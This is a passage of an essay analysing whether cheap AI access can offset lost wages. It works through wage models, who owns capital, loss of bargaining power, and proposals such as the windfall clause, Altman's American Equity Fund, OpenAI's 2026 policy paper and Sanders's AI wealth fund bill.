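The assistant in the call centres made the agents more valuable to their employer, who still needed them. A system that replaced workers would instead limit what employers would pay for the same work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine one that does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. An analyst who costs $50,000 would have to accept a fifth of that or offer something the system can't.

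Wide access to ChatGPT gives workers a better tool, but it also gives their customers and employers a cheaper alternative to them. A translator who uses ChatGPT can finish more pages a day, but her clients can use it too, and some of them will stop hiring her.

### When cheaper goods make up for lower pay

Whether cheap AI compensates people for lost pay depends partly on what happens to their real income, meaning what their money can buy. A household's real income is its wages plus its income from capital, divided by the price level.

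Suppose AI cuts by 75% the price of goods and services that make up 40% of a household's spending, and other prices stay the same. A basket that used to cost $100 now costs $70, with $60 going to the unaffected goods and services and $10 to the rest. If the household's income falls by less than 30%, it can buy everything it used to buy and have money left over. If its income falls by more, it can't afford the old basket, even with free AI.

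More generally, if AI cuts prices by a fraction *d* on a share *s* of a household's spending, the household can lose up to a fraction *s* × *d* of its income and still afford everything it bought before.

| Share of spending that AI makes cheaper | Price cut | New cost of a $100 basket | Largest affordable loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | $92.50 | 7.5% |
| 40% | 75% | $70 | 30% |
| 40% | 100% | $60 | 40% |
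| 80% | 75% | $40 | 60% |
| 80% | 95% | $24 | 76% |

If the affected goods became completely free, the household could still afford to lose only 40% of its income, up from 30%. It would help much more if AI made a larger part of the budget cheaper. A chatbot can plausibly cut the cost of legal advice, tuition and entertainment, but poor families spend most of their money on housing, food and energy, and making those much cheaper would take robots. AI could also push some prices up. If data centres competed for land and electricity and this raised prices by half on another 30% of the household's spending, the $70 basket would cost $85, and the household could afford to lose only 15% of its income.

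The fixed basket somewhat understates the gain, because people buy more of what gets cheaper. By one standard formula, a household that kept spending 40% of its budget on the cheaper goods could lose 43% of its income and be as well off as before. But it would have to accept 43% less of everything else in return for more than twice as much legal advice and entertainment.

Whether a household gains also depends on where its income comes from. Suppose wages halve, income from capital triples and a basket of goods that used to cost $100 costs $70. A household on $40,000 that gets 95% of its income from wages ends up with $25,000, which buys what about $35,700 used to buy, so it is 11% worse off. A household on the same income that gets a quarter of it from capital ends up with $45,000 and is 61% better off. To break even, a household would need to have originally received 8% of its income from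 capital. If wages vanished, it would need 23%.

If neither wages nor income from capital changes, by contrast, both households are 43% better off, and access to cheap AI has spread the gains without anyone needing to own capital. Ownership matters more as wages fall. A household with no wages and no capital can't buy anything, however cheap it is. Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital* that in this case "anyone without enough capital starves anyway" unless somebody redistributes money to them.

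People value today's AI tools at far less than a lost salary. The average American user values them at $124.50 a month, or about $1,500 a year, which is less than 4% of a $40,000 income.

### What might happen to wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model AI's change from a tool for workers to a replacement for them. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, which is roughly how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a complexity limit that rises over time. The tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one is of little use without doing more of the others.

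In this model, automation raises wages up to a point. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, and their work is valuable because production can't grow without it. But once machines can do most tasks, the remaining tasks can't occupy everyone. Some people then have to compete directly with machines, and because workers can move between tasks, everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

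In the model's starting economy, machines can do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income. The starting values imply that, with the same stock of machines, wages would hit their floor, 64% below the starting wage, once machines could do about 82% of tasks. Korinek and Suh measure wages by what they can buy, so this fall already accounts for cheaper goods. The numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't a forecast, but 82% is well within what the Charter calls "most" work.

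Investment pushes the other way. Adding machines makes people scarce again, as long as some tasks still need them. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and warns that wages may fall even if machines never learn to do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
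|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise nearly as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

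Output grows by about 2% a year in the first scenario. In the baseline AGI scenario, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, so the economy doubles about every four years. Wages stay at their floor, and almost all of the new wealth goes to the owners of the machines.

In Korinek and Suh's model, if AI also speeds up research, technology improves so quickly that wages start to rise again after the collapse. They find this plausible, but expect shortages of resources such as land and minerals to slow growth eventually. Such shortages also hurt workers. When a fixed resource takes 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. A government could protect wages by slowing automation, but the lost output grows over time until the country gives up almost everything it could have produced.

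Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a gentler conclusion. He divides work into "bottleneck" tasks that are essential for continued growth, such as producing energy, and "supplementary" tasks, such as hospitality and live performance. With enough computing power, AI does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work because the computing power needed to replace them is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) summarized this as meaning that most jobs aren't important enough to replace.

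In Restrepo's model, no worker can earn more than the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and people in supplementary jobs earn less than that. Total output keeps growing with the supply of computing power, but wages don't keep up, so the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages.

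The two models conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different economies. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with an earlier one that has no computing power, where workers earn everything. Korinek and Suh start from an economy full of machines, where wages are high because the machines need workers. People in that economy who set up a zone without AGI would have to rent machines at the new, higher price, and with the numbers Korinek and Suh use, the rent would exceed everything the zone produced. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of those. His result also covers only total wages, so many individuals could still lose.

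Computing power may limit how fast this happens. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers have the capacity of between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do the same work, that would be too little to replace billions of workers, but AI may need far less. He finds that when a shortage of computing slows the transition, the change is smooth and total wages rise throughout. When computing is plentiful and the obstacle is finding the right methods, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay.

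### Who would own the machines?

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. But if robots can use the tools, returns no longer have to fall. Piketty's argument would then hold, and nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs.

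Ownership of capital in the United States is already very unequal. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares. The richest 1% hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Poorer families keep much of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house in Kansas City won't earn much more because of AI. Most households probably get less than 23% of their income from capital, the share they would need in the example above if wages disappeared.

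The outlook is worse for poor countries. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of cheap labour and could import machines and methods to put it to use. They could no longer grow this way if machines replaced that labour. Natural resources wouldn't make up for the loss soon, since they bring in only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries. A free AI adviser could still help a farmer in Malawi, but her children might lose the chance of a factory job at about the same time. OpenAI promised to benefit all of humanity, so what happens to people in poor countries matters as much as what happens to American office workers.

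Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a labour share of zero is an extreme case. It requires either machines that replace people perfectly in every task, or capital that keeps growing forever because its returns never fall below what savers demand. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because a chip loses much of its value when a better one comes out and investors want compensation for that loss. Albrecht thinks the capital share could stop at 60%, 70% or 80%. He also warns that taxing capital while companies still need workers would reduce investment and so lower wages.

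He is probably right that the labour share is unlikely to reach zero for a long time. But if it fell from 60% to 20%, total output would have to triple to keep total wages the same. If output grew tenfold, total wages would more than triple. Pay can therefore rise while the labour share falls, and most households would gain or lose depending on whether the economy grew faster than their share of it shrank.

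Mowshowitz doesn't see why inequality should matter much if everyone is rich. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies. The Charter partly supports his view, since it promises broad benefits, not equal ones. He adds that a very small tax could make everyone rich in an economy that large. If American output grew tenfold, 6% of it would equal all the wages paid in the country today. His main objection to Trammell and Patel is that they assume people would still control the AI systems and governments could still collect the tax.

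### Why people might lose their bargaining power

Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Workers who can stop production can demand higher pay, and governments funded by their taxes have to listen to them. People who depend entirely on other people's machines have no such leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people's interests reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and economies and states need human work to function. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, for example, so it has reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. As AI takes over these roles, that reason disappears. People's deliberate influence also weakens, because people with less money and less economic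 importance have less influence over companies and politicians. On their account, this can happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling, because companies and governments that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't.

In the milder outcome, people live well on investments or state payments but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Thinking and entertainment could then be very cheap while necessities became unaffordable. OpenAI could give a person full access to a brilliant free assistant, and that person might still have no home.

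Drago and Laine compare the danger to the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil. A government that gets its money from oil has little financial reason to build schools. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had long-ruling autocrats and similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway did better still, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it had a working democracy before it found oil.

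These cases weaken the claim that people inevitably suffer once a state stops needing their work. But they support the narrower claim that people's welfare then depends much more on the institutions they already have or on what their rulers choose. Pensioners are another counterexample, since they no longer work but have great influence in most democracies. However, those democracies still need everyone else's taxes.

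Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy survives, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard. They also suggest that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit replied that such threats would frighten other people more than they would frighten a state that ran on machines, and would give that state a reason to want fewer people around. That reply is convincing, and voting rights and laws that exist before AI does most of the work are a better basis for hope about democracy.

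*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI and that people won't organise in time to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues admit that they have no concrete plan to stop the process, but someone may still find one.

The free version of ChatGPT would be vulnerable to the same process, because advertising pays for part of it. If users lost their wages and no other income replaced them, they would become less valuable to advertisers just when they most needed a free service. Drago and Laine expect most companies that sell to the public to gradually disappear as their customers lose purchasing power. OpenAI could by then earn money from other companies and governments, and free users would depend on its goodwill.

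Drago and Laine nevertheless want AI to spread widely. They recommend first building tools that make people more productive, and later AI that answers to each individual user. OpenAI says it wants something similar, but Drago and Laine also want stronger democratic institutions, and they hope this approach will keep people economically necessary.

### Competition and human work

Competition among AI companies would pass many of the gains on to users, as it did with most of the innovations that Nordhaus studied. Even Trammell and Patel expect AI developers to keep only a small part of the profits. The railways mostly enriched the people who bought and sold goods shipped by rail, and AI may likewise mostly enrich the owners of whatever it makes more useful.

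But competition also lowers the ceiling on wages. If AI can do a bookkeeper's job for $5,000 a year and a price war cuts that to $500, every business saves money and the bookkeeper loses almost all her remaining bargaining power. The things she buys get cheaper too, and whether that is enough depends on the arithmetic above. If running AI requires scarce land or electricity, competition will also let the owners of those resources charge more, so some of the gains will go to them instead of to users.

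Some human work will probably keep its value because people want a human to do it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep rising even if machines could do everything. But customers and voters may stop preferring humans. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend leaving cases to people. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

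Someone would also have to pay for the human work. Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers, but doubt that a state which no longer needs educated workers would fund the schools. In private services such as restaurants and live music, people who had lost other jobs would compete for the work and push pay down. Owners of capital would be the customers with the most money. People could still make a good living this way if there were many owners and they spent freely, which again depends on how widely ownership is spread.

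Altman and Pachocki write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that a key role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". Deciding may well remain a human role, but it will provide income only to people whose decisions others will pay for. OpenAI also can't stop its customers from automating jobs it would prefer people to keep.

### Could a personal AGI earn a living for its user?

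OpenAI's goal of giving everyone a personal AGI suggests a better answer, which is that a person whose own work has lost its value might live off what their AI earns. Altman and Pachocki don't describe how this would happen, so the idea has to be tested with an example.

Suppose a woman in Lagos has an agent that can translate and lay out a technical manual using 50 cents' worth of computing, when the usual price for the job is $200. She makes $199.50 on her first manual. Then a million other people offer the same service with the same agent, each a little cheaper than the last, until the price is close to 50 cents. Her customers then get nearly all of the benefit. Before long they don't need her, because their own personal AGIs can translate the manual.

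The agent can still translate her own documents, teach her children and fill in her tax return, which lowers her cost of living. But these savings are already included in the price side of the model, and they don't give her money for rent. People who adopt a new agent early can earn substantial money from it for a while, as the first people with websites did. Once everyone has the agent, its users can earn more than the cost of running it only if they also have something that others lack, such as land, a van, a licence or the trust of their neighbours. An agent could help people who have such assets get more out of them.

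Some people's agents would also have more computing power than others', so they could work on more problems at once and think longer about each. Drago and Laine point out that companies today must compete for the few exceptionally talented people, while anyone able to pay for the chips could run as many copies of an exceptional AI as they liked. They imagine venture capital funds launching hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for founders. Someone whose free agent could try one business idea a month would be competing with a fund that tried 500 a month.

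Equally good financial advice would not make up for a lack of money either. Trammell and Patel expect people with the same budget for investment advice to get equally good advice from AI, and people with bigger budgets to get better advice. Even if a personal AGI earned its user the same 10% a year as a billionaire, a user with $1,000 in savings would gain $100, while someone with $1 billion would gain $100 million.

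OpenAI could give each person a fixed amount of computing power to use or rent out. People who rented theirs out would earn the market price, even if everyone else had the same amount. An allowance worth $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus, would bring in at most $240 a year. To live on that income, people would need a claim on a much larger share of the world's computing power, and one that OpenAI couldn't withdraw, which would make them owners as well as users.

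## What has OpenAI proposed beyond access?

OpenAI's leaders have long recognised that cheap AI might not be enough. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay on his website, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would shift even more power from labour to capital and leave most people "worse off than they are today" unless public policy changed. He and OpenAI have suggested four ways of giving people shares, money or computing power. The table compares them with two proposals by others, the windfall clause and a bill by the US senator Bernie Sanders. None of the six proposals is binding yet.

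| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would receive | What they would get | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause, 2019 | AI companies with enormous profits | Humanity in general | Donated profits | A company's signature |
| American Equity Fund, 2021 | Large companies and landowners | US citizens over 18 | Shares and cash every year | An American tax law |
| A share of computing power, 2024 | Not specified | Everybody | Part of a future model's capacity | Not specified |
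| Public Wealth Fund, 2026 | Not specified | "Every citizen" | Investment returns | Legislation |
| 5% stake, 2026 | OpenAI and any laboratories that join | The American public | Benefits from donated shares | An agreement and probably an act of Congress |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Large AI companies | Everyone in America | Half the companies' stock, with votes and yearly payments | An act of Congress |

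### A pledge to give away extreme profits

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies make a legally binding promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them. A company could adopt this clause without waiting for any government to act.

They measured those profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of that total. It would owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits in its band, so a company would always keep more by earning more.

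In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. Today the first threshold would be roughly $120 billion in annual profit, so OpenAI, which is losing money, would owe nothing.

These rates are lower than they look. A shareholder with 22% of the company in the example, roughly the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, would have a claim on $1.1 trillion of the same profits. The clause would yield more than a 22% stake only if the company's profits exceeded about 11% of world output. But a shareholder gets cash only from dividends or from selling shares, while the clause would require a payment every year.

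O'Keefe and colleagues considered the objection that governments should tax such profits instead. They accepted that taxation might be better overall, and suggested that a company could owe less under the clause if its taxes were high. But they thought that it would be easier to persuade a few companies than a political majority, and that the money could go to people in any country. They also worried that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying.

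The promise is cheap only while enormous profits seem unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that for a company with a 1% chance of the profits in their example, the expected cost would be $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. With a 20% chance, the expected cost would be $13 billion, which directors would find much harder to justify to shareholders.

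No leading laboratory appears to have signed a windfall clause, even when signing would have cost little. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's profit cap, which it has since abolished. O'Keefe went to work for OpenAI and reviewed a draft of Altman's 2021 essay.

### Shares for every American adult

In that essay, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay it 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18, to use as they liked.

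Payment in shares is practical because a company can always issue new ones, whereas it can disguise its profits, defer them or move them abroad, and a company like OpenAI may have none for years. If the public kept all the shares it received, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half of it after 27. Altman would have barred people from selling or borrowing against future payments, but apparently not from selling shares they had already received. Poorer households would probably sell theirs to pay bills, so ownership would shift back towards the rich between payments.

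Altman estimated that the fund could pay each adult about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started with American companies worth $50 trillion and private land worth $30 trillion, assumed that both values would double, and subtracted 15% to account for the tax's effect on prices. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, to be divided among 250 million adults. More than a third of the money would come from land.

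He foresaw that some companies would move abroad to avoid the tax, so he suggested basing liability partly on how much of a company's revenue came from America. Others would avoid it by staying private, so he wanted the tax on large private companies to build up until they went public. He also thought the full rate should apply only after the American economy had grown by 50%. To keep voters from repeatedly raising the rate, he thought a constitutional amendment should limit it.

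In the essay, Altman promised "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one", although OpenAI capped its own investors' returns at the time. His plan relied on both redistribution and lower prices. He warned that redistribution alone would fail if housing, health care and education kept getting more expensive, and he expected AI to make them cheaper.

### How much would 2.5% raise?

If OpenAI alone paid the tax, it would raise very little per person. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2.5% is about $21 billion a year, or $80 for each of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States. Divided among everyone in the world, it is less than $3 each. OpenAI's valuation has since reportedly risen to $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), which would increase these amounts by about half.

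| Who pays 2.5% a year | Value taxed | Raised each year | Per US adult | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 valuation | $852 billion | $21 billion | $80 | $2.60 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 valuation | $1.25 trillion | $31 billion | $117 | $3.80 |
| Companies covered by Sanders's bill | $14 trillion | $350 billion | $1,310 | $42 |
| All US companies, Altman's 2021 figure | $50 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $4,680 | $151 |

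The third row uses the estimate by Sanders's office that half the stock of the largest AI companies is worth $7 trillion. The last row is out of date, since American companies are worth considerably more now, but even by its figures, if every large company paid, each adult would receive almost sixty times as much as from OpenAI alone at its March valuation. Businesses that use AI may also end up with more of the profit than those that build it, which is another reason to tax them all.

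Even $1.25 trillion wouldn't replace people's wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to a sceptical Prospect article on public AI funds. A 2.5% tax could raise that much only if companies were worth $480 trillion, nearly ten times Altman's 2021 figure. Company values might rise that far if AI did most of the work, but wages could fall well before then.

### A share of computing power

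In May 2024 Altman wondered on the *All-In* podcast whether people might one day receive "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Everybody would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, which he called GPT-7, and could use it, sell it or donate it to cancer research.

People could turn this form of access into income. One advantage over cash is that its value would rise if computing became scarce and everyone needed it. But chips become outdated quickly, so a fixed amount of one year's hardware would soon be worth little, whereas a shareholder keeps a claim on whatever the company builds next. People would therefore need a percentage of the world's newest computing power, renewed as companies replaced their machines.

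Altman didn't say who would pay for the computing, how large each slice would be or what would stop the supplier from reducing it. Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have turned the idea into a plan. The 2026 goal of a personal AGI is even vaguer, since it includes no right to resell anything.

### The policy paper of April 2026

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper containing its fullest set of economic proposals. On the paper's web page, OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites people to challenge them or choose among them democratically. The proposals focus on the United States, though OpenAI wrote that the conversation "must ultimately be global".

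One of OpenAI's proposals, a "Right to AI", is still about access. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants governments to treat access to AI as essential for taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. The proposal includes free or cheap access points, especially for schools, libraries and underserved communities. Taxpayers would cover at least some of the cost, and much of that money would go to AI companies, possibly including OpenAI, unless the access points ran on open-weight or publicly owned models.

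OpenAI also wrote in the paper that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". Of its statements, this one fits worst with its other promises. It said people need AI that is useful, affordable and private and that gives them more control over their lives. In the sentence before the quoted one, OpenAI wrote that some systems may need to stay under control for safety. A charitable reading is that nobody should lose their livelihood because a dangerous model is off limits to them.

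But it also lowers the standard for access. Altman wrote in *Our principles* that same month of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. If an adequate model is enough, a free plan that runs on OpenAI's smallest model already meets the standard. OpenAI also can't ensure that people will be able to participate without the strongest models, since those with weaker models will have to compete against people using the strongest ones.

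The Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in growth driven by AI. It would hold long-term assets in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to the Progress wiki's entry on *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a machine-written summary from a site that favours taxing land, OpenAI did not specify the fund's size, source of money or governance. OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to start it, though Altman had been far more specific in 2021.

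OpenAI warned that income may shift from wages to profits and capital gains, which would undermine the payroll taxes that pay for much of America's welfare system. It suggested taxing capital more, through higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, on corporate income or on lasting profits from AI. It also raised the possibility of taxing automated labour and of giving tax credits to companies that keep and retrain their workers. OpenAI proposed no rates and didn't choose among these options, which would affect it differently. It would owe no corporate income tax while it loses money, but a tax on automated labour could apply to every agent it sells.

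Other ideas deal with the transition. Unemployment support would expand automatically when job figures worsened, and benefits would follow workers from one employer to another. OpenAI also urged employers to pass on savings from AI as "efficiency dividends", such as better pensions or trials of a four-day week. This would be voluntary, and employers whose workers have lost bargaining power would have the least reason to do it.

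### Welcome and suspicion

In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, argued that the paper deserved to be taken seriously and called it more visionary and comprehensive than anything American policymakers had produced. He was most interested in the Public Wealth Fund because he expected wealth to go mostly to those who "own the robots", and he suggested filling the gap in its funding with Altman's 2.5% tax. He knew that technology companies tend to serve their own interests, but he thought politicians had left a vacuum and should now turn the ideas into policy.

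Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, described OpenAI's paper as advertising presented as policy. His best evidence is OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a bill the California legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required audits of the most advanced models and reports of safety incidents, and would have set up a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it, and he did. OpenAI's paper proposes auditing, incident reporting and wider access to AI. Salvaggio concedes that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a single state regulating AI, rather than to the bill's aims. SB 1047 also had little to do with sharing money. Still, it shows that OpenAI may support an idea in general but oppose a law that puts it into practice. Goldman (2026) reported that other critics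 called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

Salvaggio also noticed that OpenAI moves quickly from the needs of schools and libraries to subsidies for the energy infrastructure that AI companies want. He objected that a Public Wealth Fund would enrol every citizen in a kind of AI mutual fund and tie social programmes to the industry's success. This is somewhat unfair, since the proposal calls for diversified investments, but his point about incentives still holds. Altman argued in 2021 that people who own a slice of American companies will want those companies to do well, which he considered an advantage. But they might also oppose a safety rule that would reduce their payments.

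### The August grants

OpenAI had promised to fund research on its ideas, and more than 400 people and organisations responded. In August it chose 14 projects in the United States, the European Union, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits, and will report in 2027.

Several of the projects address questions the April paper left open. The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare ways of spreading ownership, such as employee shares, pension funds and social wealth funds. The Tax Foundation will study how to raise revenue if income moves from wages to capital. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The Windfall Trust, which works on economic policy for advanced AI,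 will run national working groups and an international one.

When OpenAI announced the grants, it wrote that broad access to AI is "only part of the equation". It said that whether AI serves the many would also depend on how societies choose to distribute its benefits, and that technology companies should not make those choices alone. This is the company's clearest admission that access alone won't fulfil its promise.

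The grants are small given what OpenAI has admitted. They average about $71,000 in cash per project, while OpenAI has recently been losing about $1 million every ten minutes. Policy research is cheap, so the grants may still produce something valuable. But they fund studies of how to share wealth, and nobody outside the projects receives any of the money.

### Five per cent or fifty?

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something much bolder. Under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, the largest AI companies would have to pay a 50% tax once, in stock. His Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions that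 hurt the public. The bill therefore addresses control of the companies as well as income, unlike any of OpenAI's economic proposals.

Sanders's proposed tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI and would force mixed businesses to separate their AI operations within 90 days, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge. Seger and colleagues gave a similar reason for sharing AI's profits, that the models learn from centuries of human work. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. He also warns that a government can't neutrally regulate a company it partly owns.

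Altman asked to meet Sanders shortly after the senator first described the plan. According to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, Altman said he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but couldn't support a 50% stake. Donald Trump was also speaking warmly of a "partnership with the American public".

In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) says that OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund. Tom's Hardware reports that Altman wanted every leading American AI lab to contribute the same percentage, with Alaska's oil fund as the model. The Next Web named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants but said it was unclear whether any would agree. Axios' *OpenAI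 courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, is only about $125 for each person in the United States. If the fund paid out 5% a year, as Sanders proposes for his, each person would get about $6 a year. If it held 5% of every company that Sanders's bill covers, the payment would be about $100 a year.

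OpenAI might gain more from the gift than the public would. When the report appeared, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models widely, and a government with a stake in the company would have a financial reason to approve. One investor in OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move". But public shareholdings can be profitable. The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel had gained nearly 400% in less than a year.

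About seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), Schena, who has studied such funds for nearly twenty years, doubts that Washington has the discipline to run one. Alaska's fund has paid residents every year since 1982, but the amount varies, from more than $3,200 in 2022 to $1,200 in 2026, and the state also uses the fund to support its budget. An AI fund would be riskier because many AI companies have no profits to distribute. Sanders's office says that companies would bear the losses if share prices fell, but people who relied on the payments would lose income too.

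By late October, the proposals for a public stake had come to nothing. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension funds were likely to profit from AI long before any national fund existed.

### Americans or everyone?

Altman's 2021 fund would pay American citizens, Sanders's would pay everyone in America, and the 5% stake would go to the US government. OpenAI's Charter promises benefits to all of humanity, but Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so an American fund could fully succeed and still leave out nearly everyone the promise covers. Most ChatGPT users also live outside the United States.

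It might even take money from them. If OpenAI's shareholders gave up 5% of the company in proportion to their holdings, the Foundation's 22% would fall to about 21%. At the March valuation, more than $9 billion would move from a charity meant to serve humanity to a fund for Americans. Under Sanders's bill, the Foundation could lose half its stake.

An equal worldwide payment would do the most good for the poorest. The $151 in the last row of the table above is a small part of an American's income, but nearly two months' income for many people in Malawi. The obstacle is political, since Congress answers to voters who would get $151 instead of $4,680. Other countries could tax American AI companies on the revenue they earn locally, much as Altman proposed to do with companies that left America. That might work for India or Brazil, but it would raise almost nothing in Malawi, where OpenAI earns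 very little. The windfall clause could send money across borders, but O'Keefe and colleagues left the question of how to distribute the money for later research.

### Can OpenAI bind itself?

OpenAI doesn't commit itself to anything by publishing a proposal to governments. If Congress never creates a wealth fund, OpenAI won't have broken a promise, and it can oppose any particular bill by arguing that the rate is too high or the design is wrong.

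OpenAI can reasonably reply that only governments can legitimately redistribute wealth. An elected legislature can tax every company by the same rules, and voters can replace it. A company that decided for itself who deserved money would hold the sort of power that the Charter warns about. In 2015 Altman imagined five people deciding how to use AI for the good of the world, and few people would want to return to that idea. A company that gave away 2.5% of itself every year would also be at a disadvantage if it acted alone, because investors would prefer shares in a rival that didn't.

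But this is a reason to let governments decide who receives the money. OpenAI can give up its own without a mandate, as it did in 2019 when it capped its investors' returns. It could sign a contract now to transfer a fixed percentage of its shares to a public fund as soon as Congress or a group of countries created one. To protect itself from rivals, it could make the transfer conditional on their contributing the same percentage. The contract would cost OpenAI nothing until the transfer, and would give the public a claim to the 5% that Altman has so far only discussed.
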